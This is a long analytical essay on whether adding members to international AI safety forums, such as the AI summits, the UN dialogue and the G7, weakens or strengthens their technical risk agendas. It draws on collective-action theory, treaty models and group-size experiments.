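# Does broadening the membership of AI safety forums dilute or strengthen their technical risk agendas?

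## AI safety forums, their membership and their agendas

AI safety forums are recurring international meetings or bodies where governments, sometimes with companies, scientists and civil society groups, discuss or decide how to address the dangers of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with 28 countries and the European Union taking part. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its own AI dialogue to all 193 member states. Diplomats and researchers disagree about how this growth affects work on specific technical dangers. Some expect a wider membership to make discussions vaguer and spread them across more subjects. Others expect it to draw attention to neglected dangers and secure commitments from more of the governments and companies that have to address those dangers.

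Very few countries can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports UN figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The harms reach many more countries, because borders do not easily contain access to AI models, as *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) points out. A criminal in a country with no AI industry can use an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital in a third country.

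In a policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn that a summit open to every state could lose its focus and struggle to reach agreement. They would have a core group govern the most advanced systems, and their list of sixteen possible members includes no African or Latin American country. Their warning is a judgement based on experience with other large institutions, and they do not test it on AI forums.

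Supporters of broad membership stress that AI's harms can spread widely. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, argues that global rules are needed to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and to detect and respond to incidents that cross jurisdictions. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN initiatives it sampled, while 118 belonged to none. The Secretary-General's advisers were likely to favour a UN forum, but that preference does not affect the count of absent countries.

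### Who sits where

The AI summits have moved from Bletchley to Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Geneva will host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Governments, companies and civil society groups attend.

Government bodies that test AI models have their own network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members come from nine countries and the European Union, and China is not among them.

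The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the EU also takes part. When France hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes every member state, along with companies, academics and civil society. A scientific panel of 40 experts gives it an annual assessment of the evidence.

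The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs the AI for Good summit with other UN bodies. Its 2026 programme included the security of AI agents, model testing, deepfakes and energy demand.

China is also setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country had joined.

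### Broadening and scope

Broadening can mean adding states, adding kinds of participant, or admitting more attendees. The UN dialogue added states. The Évian lunch added a kind of participant, while the G7 kept its seven members. Attendance can grow without either change, and it is a poor guide to who endorses a text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that a summit on AI in Africa, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, drew over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Forty-nine states, all members of the African Union, endorsed the summit's declaration.

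Adding a state to a forum may add a veto, while adding a company brings in someone who can promise to change a product. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the safety commitments AI companies made at Seoul could not have come out of a state-focused venue such as the G7. This slightly overstates the case, since the White House had obtained voluntary safeguards from seven AI companies in July 2023 without a summit. Seoul did broaden participation, with the Chinese company Zhipu AI joining the American developers.

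A forum's scope, the range of subjects it takes up, can widen without new members. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris had five workstreams, with safety as one part of the workstream on trust. Velasco objects that senior representatives cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one summit, so they either spread their attention thinly or neglect some subjects. This objection is about scope and would apply even if the same 28 countries had attended every summit.

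A forum's size does not determine its scope. The G7 is small but has a wide scope, and its leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a narrow scope, although every UN member state has ratified it. Velasco and colleagues credit part of its success to its clearly defined subject.

Membership and scope influence each other because new members bring their own priorities. In the consultation before the UN dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If that pattern holds generally, adding governments would shift an agenda toward capacity-building, while adding civil society groups would shift it toward safety.

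### Vetoes, hosts and chairs

Many UN negotiations work by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no member formally objects. This is looser than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a paragraph can stay silent and let it through. If each member independently had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, the sentence would pass in a group of *n* members with probability 0.99ⁿ, or about 75% for 29 members (the size of Bletchley) and 14% for 193.

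States object in blocs and trade their objections for concessions elsewhere, so a forum has far fewer independent vetoes than members. One determined government can also block a text even in a group of ten. Which states join matters a good deal, as well as how many.

Governments at the AI summits choose whether to sign each declaration. China signed at Bletchley, declined at Seoul and signed again at Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). When a government refuses, the declaration loses a signatory but its wording stays the same. However, organisers who want many signatories may soften the wording beforehand, so making signature optional does not remove the pressure to be vague.

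Hosts and chairs also shape the agenda. The host of an AI summit chooses the theme and much of the guest list. For Geneva in 2027, the Swiss government has set the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Velasco and colleagues argue that a host that sets the agenda alone may get decisive results but serve its own national interest, while an open process admits more views but may lose focus. They add that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts may lack.

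In a consensus negotiation, the chair usually has more freedom over the text than over the subject. Chairs propose the order of business, draft compromises and judge when no objections remain.

### Testing models and sharing computing power

A forum's technical risk agenda is its work on measuring, testing for and limiting specific hazards of AI systems. One item might be testing whether models can help with cyberattacks. Testers place a model in an isolated, simulated computer network, ask it to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, and record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. The forum's job is to agree on which tasks count, what result should cause alarm, who runs the tests, and what a developer must do when a model reaches that result.

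At Seoul, states agreed to define risk thresholds and suitable responses to them, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The institutes' network works on AI measurement and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

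An agenda item on access to computing power covers who can obtain the chips and data centres that AI needs, and whether richer countries should help poorer ones get them. The UN AI Advisory Body found that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models is in a developing country. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a prominent model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have internet access.

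This second item is a substantive concern. Klein and Patrick count broad access to AI's benefits among the four main functions of global AI governance, alongside scientific understanding, common standards and collective security. For a government whose clinics and schools have no useful AI, missing out on these benefits may be the more pressing loss.

Access also affects safety, because a country without computing power or trained staff cannot run the cyberattack test itself and has to trust someone else's result. Okolo and Raji describe systems trained on Western data that fit local conditions badly, a fault that testers in California or London may never look for. But a session on access can displace a session on testing, and whether it does has to be checked case by case.

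### Four measures

A forum dilutes its technical risk agenda when it gives the agenda less attention, precision or follow-through. It strengthens the agenda when it covers more hazards, makes more precise commitments, or has more of the relevant actors carrying them out. Four measures track these changes, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | What to count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agenda | Sessions, workstreams or paragraphs on technical risks, as a fraction of the total | A longer meeting lowers the share even if the hours on safety stay the same |
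| Range of hazards named | Distinct dangers, described closely enough for someone to test for them | A long list may oblige nobody to do anything |
| Specific commitments | Promises that name who will do what, and by when | Easy promises count as much as hard ones |
| Follow-through | Promises kept by their date, and who kept them | A forum that promises little can score well |

A forum can give safety a smaller share of its agenda and still secure more specific safety commitments at the same meeting. The Seoul summit's agenda extended beyond safety, so safety's share fell. Yet companies there promised safety frameworks for their most capable systems and agreed to present them in Paris, a commitment with a named party, a task and a date. The UN's scientific panel shows a different mix. Its first report covers dangers from cyber risk to chatbots' effects on mental health, but its co-chairs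 chose not to make policy recommendations.

The value of an extra member also depends on the hazard, because the relevant actors differ. If the United States and China kept a promise about how developers train large models, it would cover about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The other 191 UN members could add at most the remaining tenth. Those members would matter more to a promise to report AI-assisted cyberattacks, because the victims and the evidence may be in any country.

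### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing a forum before and after it grew, or comparing the Bletchley summit with the UN dialogue, would not settle the question, because too much else differed besides the membership.

The host government is the most difficult confounding factor because it shapes both the guest list and the agenda. A host that cares about development will probably invite more developing countries and schedule more sessions on access, so both would increase even if the new guests had no influence on the agenda.

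The later, larger forums also look worse because of when they met. Bletchley and Seoul could produce the first international declaration on advanced AI safety and the first company commitments of their kind, while later meetings had the slower work of carrying these out and had to compete with more events for ministers' time.

US politics also changed, with a new administration taking office between the Seoul and Paris summits. By July 2026 the US delegate at the UN dialogue was stressing adoption and economic growth, and a presidential order the month before had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The US position in 2026 would have been different even at a summit with Bletchley's original guest list.

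AI itself changed more than anything else between Bletchley and the UN dialogue. According to the UN panel's report, as cited by Tanner and colleagues, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that pace had held for the 32 months between the two events, task length would have grown between 24-fold and 256-fold. A later forum would name more hazards than an earlier one regardless of its membership, so comparing forums by the number of hazards they name favours the larger ones, which came later.

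Better comparisons hold some of these factors constant. The AI summits offer one, because they have had two tracks, a larger one that included China and a smaller one for allies of the United States, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. When both tracks meet under one host in the same week, the date and the level of technology are the same for each. But the smaller group consists of allies, so if it agrees on more, mutual trust may explain the result as well as size does.

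## What theories of group size predict

The AI forums differ in so many ways besides size that their record alone cannot show the effect of size. Economists and political scientists have theorized about the effect of group size since the 1960s, mostly with pollution treaties and trade agreements in mind. They have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about whether a state can benefit without joining and whether all members have to promise the same thing.

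### Free riding in large groups

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that large groups are less likely than small ones to provide goods that every member enjoys whether or not they helped to pay, such as a clean lake. Olson assumed that each member weighs its own costs against its own share of the benefit. Suppose cleaning a lake costs 30 and is worth 100 to the towns around it. With two equal towns, each gains 50, so either would pay for the whole job. With ten, each gains 10, so none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 70 after paying for it. Larger groups also cost more to organise, and people in them are less likely to notice when one member contributes nothing.

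A large group can still get a shared benefit if one member gains enough to pay for it alone. Suppose a project costs 30 and brings 193 towns a total benefit of 100. If one town stood to gain 40 of that, it would pay for the project itself and the other 192 would benefit for free. Research on testing AI models may work like this. A government that fears heavy losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks has reason to fund testing methods by itself, and once it publishes them, every other government can use them. It has much less reason to restrain its own AI companies alone, because foreign competitors would gain.

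The economist Scott Barrett applied the same reasoning to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which presents two models of agreements that no outside authority can enforce. In both, an agreement did little good when many countries shared the resource. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a worked example with identical countries. Each country benefits from the total cut in pollution, *Q*, and pays for its own cut, *q*, so its net benefit is *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *w* and *c* are fixed numbers. Countries that sign choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group. Each of the others chooses the cut that is best for itself, and any country may join or leave.

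A country acting alone cuts its pollution by *w*/*c*. When *k* countries sign, each cuts *k* times as much, because it now counts the benefit to all *k* of them. With ten countries, *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, Barrett gets these results:

| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Net benefit to a signatory | Net benefit to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
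| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country deciding whether to join two others would get 4,600 either way, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by not joining, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. It would still stop at three if more countries shared the problem, but by the same formulas it would achieve 1.5% of the possible gain with 28 countries and 0.03% with 193.

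The figure of three depends on the cost and benefit curves in the model. With other curves, Barrett found stable agreements of anything from no countries to all of them, but when many countries shared the problem, large agreements were stable only where cooperation gained them little. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, which adds trade in fuel and consumer goods to the basic model, also finds that stable groups can be considerably larger than three.

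Barrett then modelled countries that deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a defector by giving up their own efforts. If countries care enough about the future, this threat can in principle sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But carrying it out also hurts the countries doing the punishing, and their combined loss grows with their number. They would rather renegotiate, and the defector knows this. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used this point to prove a version of Olson's claim that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The limit depends on the problem. It can be below three or as high as 200 or more, but a group of 200 can sustain full cooperation only when its members have little to gain from it. In calculations for the FAO report, the largest group able to sustain full cooperation rose from 67 countries to 102 as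 the gains from cooperating fell by more than half.

This gives reason to suspect that an AI text signed by nearly every government requires nothing they would not have done anyway. But newcomers need not weaken the promises of existing members. In the ten-country example, each signatory cuts 120 when there are three signatories and 160 when there are four, and the difficulty is getting the fourth to sign. Attending an AI forum is also a very small burden compared with cutting pollution, so free riding should have little effect on who attends. It should start to matter when the forum asks its members for something burdensome.

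### Key countries and clubs

Some scholars would choose members by how much they matter to the problem. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, starts from political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that if every party must consent, the result can be no more ambitious than the least willing party will accept. Victor therefore proposes negotiating the key climate agreements among fewer countries, limited to the most important ones. Payne (2011), in *Scaling down climate action*, gives the figures behind a later version of this idea. A dozen countries produce 74% of fossil-fuel emissions, while UN climate talks need the agreement of 193.

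AI computing power is even more concentrated, in the United States and China. But Victor's approach also requires the important countries to be able to agree, and these two are rivals. If either is the least willing party, excluding other countries does not make the text more ambitious.

Underdal's law has exceptions, too. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that unanimity does not always favour the weakest proposal, and that the outcome depends partly on the order of voting and on what happens if no proposal passes. Suppose that, without an agreement, several large markets will each impose their own tests on imported AI systems. A reluctant exporter may then prefer one demanding international test to several national ones.

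The economist William Nordhaus also expects voluntary climate agreements to stay small, but proposes penalising outsiders to address this. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), his basic model assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare and that countries differ only in size. Each government then sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon multiplied by its country's share of world output. A country with a tenth of world output therefore ignores nine tenths of the harm it causes. The resulting price, averaged over the world's actual economies, is about 12% of the efficient one. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions have two or three members.

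Members of the climate club Nordhaus proposes would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries as long as the agreed price was no higher than $50 a tonne. For a club to work, members must share something of value and still gain from it after paying their dues, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and none of them can want to leave. People who want small AI forums can use Nordhaus's account of the problem but not his solution, because the tariff is meant to bring many countries into a demanding agreement.

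An AI club would probably have to withhold chips or access to models from non-members. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes. Such restrictions are costly for the seller and give the buyer a reason to develop its own technology. A club without the United States would also have much less to withhold. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that countries would see strong trade restrictions as credible or legitimate, and recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. The equivalent for AI might be one agreement on testing frontier models and another on reporting cyberattacks, each with its own members.

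### When members can make different promises

Many scholars believe in a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement with more members has to require less of each. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Gilligan illustrates the trade-off with a model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998). Eleven states are numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, and those that join the agreement vote on a single limit. Under simple majority voting, the limit is the one the middle member prefers. That member is state 6 if all eleven join, but if only the five greenest join, it is state 3, which wants a much stricter limit.

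In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the proposal fails and bargaining continues, possibly with a different proposer. Once an agreement is in force, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

Gilligan gives an example of five states. Left alone, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states lowers the total to 3.47, and adding the fifth lowers it to 2.18. The fifth state cuts its emissions to 1.34, and the other four cut their combined emissions from 1.47 to 0.84. The four accept a tougher deal to secure the fifth state's cut, which benefits them. The fifth state wants permission to pollute but gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more.

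An AI forum could use the same approach. One government might promise that its developers will test every frontier model before release, another that it will report AI-assisted attacks within three days, and a third only that it will name an emergency contact. The third promise is weak, but it gives the first government no reason to require less testing.

The forum would still need some shared text, because a definition of a dangerous capability or a method of measuring it is useful only if everyone uses the same one. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can return in such cases and gives the example of the EU's single currency. A currency union has one money supply, and the euro's founders argued about whether to let the less committed states wait. New members might therefore make the definitions in an AI declaration vaguer while leaving its national commitments unchanged or adding to them.

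Gilligan's result also requires that states cannot free-ride by refusing to sign. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, and it signs only because refusing would leave all five polluting while talks went on. In Barrett's model, refusing causes no such delay, which is the main reason the two models disagree. Gilligan also assumes that what a state would do on its own does not depend on what others do. This is doubtful for AI, because a government that sees a rival skip safety tests may skip them too to keep up.

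Separate promises also take work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that tailored two-party agreements avoid offering every state the same terms regardless of its costs, but multiply the work of reaching agreement. If every pair of states needed its own deal, 28 states would need 378 deals and 193 would need 18,528. A schedule with one entry per country takes much less work, though someone still has to check 193 entries.

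### Trading across issues

Each of those 18,528 pairs is also a possible trade. Negotiators call it issue linkage when they settle two subjects together because they could not settle either separately. Suppose that country A hosts AI developers and wants country B to report AI-assisted cyberattacks. A would gain 5 from the reports and B would lose 2. B wants time on A's computing clusters, from which B would gain 6 and A would lose 3. Each deal fails separately because one side only loses. If they combine the two, A gains 2 overall and B gains 4.

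Ho and colleagues raise a similar possibility, which they call speculative, that sharing access to frontier AI could give states a reason to join a system of safety rules. One drawback of linkage is a wider scope, because computing power now takes up part of the agenda. Linkage also gives B a reason to hold back reports it would otherwise have sent without asking for anything in return.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjecture that states will restrict an institution's membership when members have strong incentives to cheat, or when states are unsure what the others want. They expect a larger membership when the main dispute is over who gets what, because more members make more trades possible. They also expect an institution to cover more issues as its membership grows, and as disputes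 over who gets what and incentives to cheat become more serious.

These are predictions about the institutions governments will choose, and governments can choose badly. They still suggest that the right size for a forum depends on its task. A limit on training frontier models favors a small membership because governments have strong reasons to cheat, while sharing computing power favors a large one because the dispute is mostly about distribution. A forum that handles both tasks would therefore have no single best size.

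### Starting small and admitting others later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others as their policies move closer to the founders'. A voting rule can help protect what the founders agreed. Suppose the five greenest of the eleven states have settled on state 3's limit, and changing it requires two thirds of the votes. States 4 and 5 already want a looser limit. If states 6, 7 and 8 join, five of the eight members want to loosen it, which is not enough. If state 9 also joins, six of the nine do, which is enough. The founders can therefore safely admit state 9 only if some of the newcomers have come to accept the limit by then.

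This protects only what the forum has already agreed. Participants negotiate a new declaration at each AI summit, so earlier wording survives only if the next host and the signatories choose to repeat it. Under a consensus rule, any member, founder or newcomer, could block a change to an old text, including one that would strengthen it.

A later paper, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, finds that a small coalition can become a large one if members cooperate only partially, though broad agreements tend to be shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off between breadth and depth to affect a group's first trade agreement but not its follow-up agreements. If the same is true of AI safety forums, membership matters most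 when a forum makes its first agreement.

The case for admitting more countries early rests largely on the spread of AI capabilities. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research group GovAI before the Bletchley summit, Adan argues that many more countries will eventually have the capabilities that only a few have today. One country that fails to stop the publication of AI tools useful for making biological weapons could endanger all the others. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs a billion dollars to train now would cost ten million in four years.

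Supporters of small groups can reply that these countries could join in four years. Adan answers that early agreements can lock in terms that latecomers will not accept. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which wealthy countries led and which seem to have faltered partly because the excluded countries distrusted them. She accepts that small forums reach consensus faster and that, for now, the countries with leading developers may be able to deal with much of the risk among themselves.

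The argument for early admission is therefore stronger for hazards that older, cheaper models also pose than for those limited to the largest training runs. A rule for the largest training runs will apply to only a few countries for some years, because the frontier keeps advancing beyond what other countries can build. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it is four years old and cheap. Rules on releasing such models need the participation of countries that will soon be able to build them, and drafting those rules takes years.

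### An invented example with 28, 88 and 193 states

Suppose each state in a forum has a 0.98 probability of accepting a precise clause and a 0.05 probability of spotting a hazard everyone else has overlooked, and that states decide independently. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the number of members starts to matter.

| | 28 states | 88 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|---|
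| Probability that all accept the clause | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Probability that at least one spots the hazard | 0.76 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Average number accepting, if states may opt out | 27.4 | 86.2 | 189.1 |

Expanding the forum from 28 states to 88 makes it much better at finding the hazard but much less able to agree on the clause. Expanding it from 88 to 193 adds almost nothing to the search and nearly rules out agreement. If one meeting has to do both, its chance of success is highest with about 25 states, at 0.44. Collecting warnings from 193 states and having 28 negotiate the clause would raise the chance to 0.57.

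The harder a hazard is to spot, the larger a forum can grow before new members stop adding much to the chance of detecting it. If each state has a 0.005 chance of noticing the hazard, the probability that at least one notices it is 0.13 with 28 states, 0.36 with 88 and 0.62 with 193. Such a hazard might be a fault that appears only in a few languages, or a type of fraud that has so far reached only one region.

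However, states seldom decide independently. If the 193 states vote in ten blocs, and each bloc accepts the clause with probability 0.98, all of them accept it with probability 0.82, which is higher than for 28 independent states. But a bloc may bargain harder than its members would separately, and if each bloc accepts with probability 0.90, the probability that all ten accept falls to 0.35. Blocs can also make a large membership less useful for spotting hazards. If the states in each bloc share the same information and would notice the same things, the 193 states in ten blocs have only a 0.40 probability of spotting the hazard.

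Letting states opt out changes the calculation more than anything else, because one refusal can no longer stop the clause. A larger forum then gets more acceptances, an average of 189 if all 193 states are members, but the clause's effect depends on which states refuse. A clause on training frontier models needs the United States and China, and on these figures the chance that both accept is 0.96 whatever the size of the forum.

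### How new members change the agenda

A forum also has to divide its time. In a hypothetical forum of 28 states, 20 want to spend 60% of a meeting on frontier AI risk and the other eight want to spend 20%. If the organisers take the average, frontier risk gets 49% of the time. If 60 more states join, each wanting 20%, the average falls to 29%. In a sixteen-hour meeting, that is a drop from nearly eight hours to less than five.

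A majority vote would produce a larger fall, from the 60% that most of the original members want to the 20% that most of the enlarged forum wants. In both cases, the newcomers' preferences cause the fall. If the sixty new states had also wanted 60%, the average would have risen to 56%.

The founders could keep the time for frontier risk from falling by reserving a session of nearly eight hours for it before the new members arrive. The newcomers' subjects would then have to share the remaining time, or the meeting would have to run longer. But reserving time wouldn't raise the chance of agreeing on a precise clause, which is still 0.17 if all 88 states have to approve the session's output.

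### What would show each theory to be right

Each theory implies something that researchers could look for in the record of a forum.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding (Olson, Barrett) | Texts with many signatories ask for little beyond what states already do | Many states accept costly duties with no penalty for staying out |
| Key countries (Victor) | A few major AI powers agree on stricter terms than a larger forum could | The major powers are themselves the ones that block agreement |
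| Clubs (Nordhaus) | States join a demanding agreement after members start to penalise outsiders | Outsiders put up with the penalty, or members stop applying it |
| Different obligations (Gilligan) | Existing members keep or strengthen their own promises when less willing states join | Existing members weaken their promises to match the newcomers' |
| Issue linkage | States make safety promises in return for something else they want | Other subjects take up time and bring no safety promises |
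| Sequential admission (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) | Early rules survive as members join, and newcomers adopt them | Newcomers loosen the rules, or refuse to join because they had no part in writing them |
| Diffusion (Adan) | Countries that joined early apply the rules once they have the technology, and excluded countries resist | Late joiners comply just as readily |

A text with many signatories and weak promises fits Barrett's theory, but a host that wanted a weak text from the start could produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what states would have done without the agreement, or to run experiments in which only the size of the group changes.

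Gilligan's theory is easier to check because shared definitions and national commitments can be compared within one document. If the definitions become vaguer as a forum grows but the commitments do not, the requirement for common wording is causing the vagueness. If both become vaguer at the same rate, letting members make different commitments has not helped.

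## Experiments and treaty data on group size

Economists have run experiments on group size for decades, with students standing in for states and small sums of money or course credit standing in for shared benefits such as a cleaner lake. Political scientists have recorded which countries joined which treaties. Neither group studied AI forums, but their results bear on two assumptions behind the case for small forums: that people contribute less in larger groups, and that demanding agreements drive members away.

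### Free riding in groups of 4 to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave each player 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A player could keep a token and earn one cent, or put it into a group account that paid every member of the group a smaller amount, usually 0.30 or 0.75 of a cent. Keeping a token always earned its owner more, so a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing. But in a group of four, a token that paid each member 0.30 of a cent earned the group 1.2 cents, so every member would earn more if everyone contributed all their tokens than if everyone kept them.

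The economists ran 87 of these games with 1,908 students from Indiana University and the University of Arizona, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Because a hundred people would not fit in a laboratory and paying them would have cost too much, most of the games ran over several weeks, with students logging on once a round and earning up to three points on their final course average.

Large groups did no worse than small ones. When each token given to the group paid every member 0.30 of a cent, groups of 40 and 100 gave more on average than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 of a cent, size made no discernible difference. Course credit does not seem to explain the large groups' giving, because giving was higher still in three 40-player games with cash rewards. The results may understate how willing players in the 100-player games were to give, because the software recorded missed rounds as zero contributions,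 and these made up more than a third of decisions in the later rounds.

However, a token was worth far more to a large group, because the economists held each member's return fixed while adding members.

| Group size | Return to each member from a token (cents) | Return to the whole group (cents) | Gain per player per round if all give everything | Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | $0.10 | Lower |
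| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | $1.00 | Lower |
| 40 | 0.30 | 12 | $5.50 | Higher |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30 | $14.50 | Higher |
| 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 | $0.10 | Lower |

The last row of the table comes closest to Olson's lake, where each town's share of the benefit shrank as the number of towns grew. Forty players who each received 0.03 of a cent from a token gave about as little as groups of four had given at 0.30. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had found the same pattern in groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups gave less when each member's return fell as the group grew, but not when the return stayed the same.

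Whether free riding gets worse as an AI forum grows may therefore depend on what the forum provides. A published testing method is as useful to each government when 193 use it as when 28 do, but each new user of a shared computing cluster leaves less computing time for the others.

Isaac and colleagues suggest that players gave tokens partly as a signal, hoping that others would follow. In a group of four where each token given returns 0.30 of a cent to every player, a player who gives one token breaks even only if the other three give an average of 0.78 tokens each. In a group of 100, the others need to average only 0.02, so the signal is much more likely to be profitable. With 40 players and a return of 0.03 of a cent, the others need to average 0.83, and giving was low there too. The explanation is incomplete because it also implies that group size should have affected giving at a return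 of 0.75 of a cent, which it did not.

Players tended to give less as a game went on, but the decline was slower when they expected more rounds. In ten-player games of 40 rounds, giving fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%, compared with a fall from 51% to 19.2% in a game of 60 rounds. This is mildly encouraging for a forum that meets every year with no planned end, although the 60-round result comes from a single group of very experienced players.

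Unlike diplomats, the students also had no legislature or national industry to answer to, and they all had the same resources. Each could contribute without the others' consent, so these games can test claims about free riding but not about vetoes.

### Knowing where the danger starts

Many dangers get abruptly worse past some point, and people may not know where that point is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this with a game played by 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

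Each player had €20 in reserve and €11 to spend on chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each of the ten players earned €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged to buy a certain number of chips themselves, but they were free to ignore both.

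Each player ends with €32.50 if everyone buys 15 chips and €16 if nobody buys any. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each ends with €22.75, because the group then has only 135 chips and everyone loses €15. Once players expect the others to keep their word, they earn more by keeping theirs.

In other groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Each chip beyond the hundredth therefore lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned €0.20, although it brought the group €2 in total. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran versions in which the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

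| What players knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, then bought about half as many chips. Of these players, 82% broke their pledges when only the threshold was uncertain and 75% when the size of the loss was also uncertain, compared with 2% of players who knew the threshold. All the students came from the same university, so there is little reason to think either set of players was more inclined to cooperate. Players who knew the exact threshold had a selfish reason to keep their promises, and they reported more trust in one another in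 a questionnaire afterwards. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

Partial knowledge of the threshold may not be enough. On these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, so halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would leave players just as tempted to hold back. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation breaks down when uncertainty passes a dividing line like this one, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around that line. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which sums up the later experiments, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups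 facing none.

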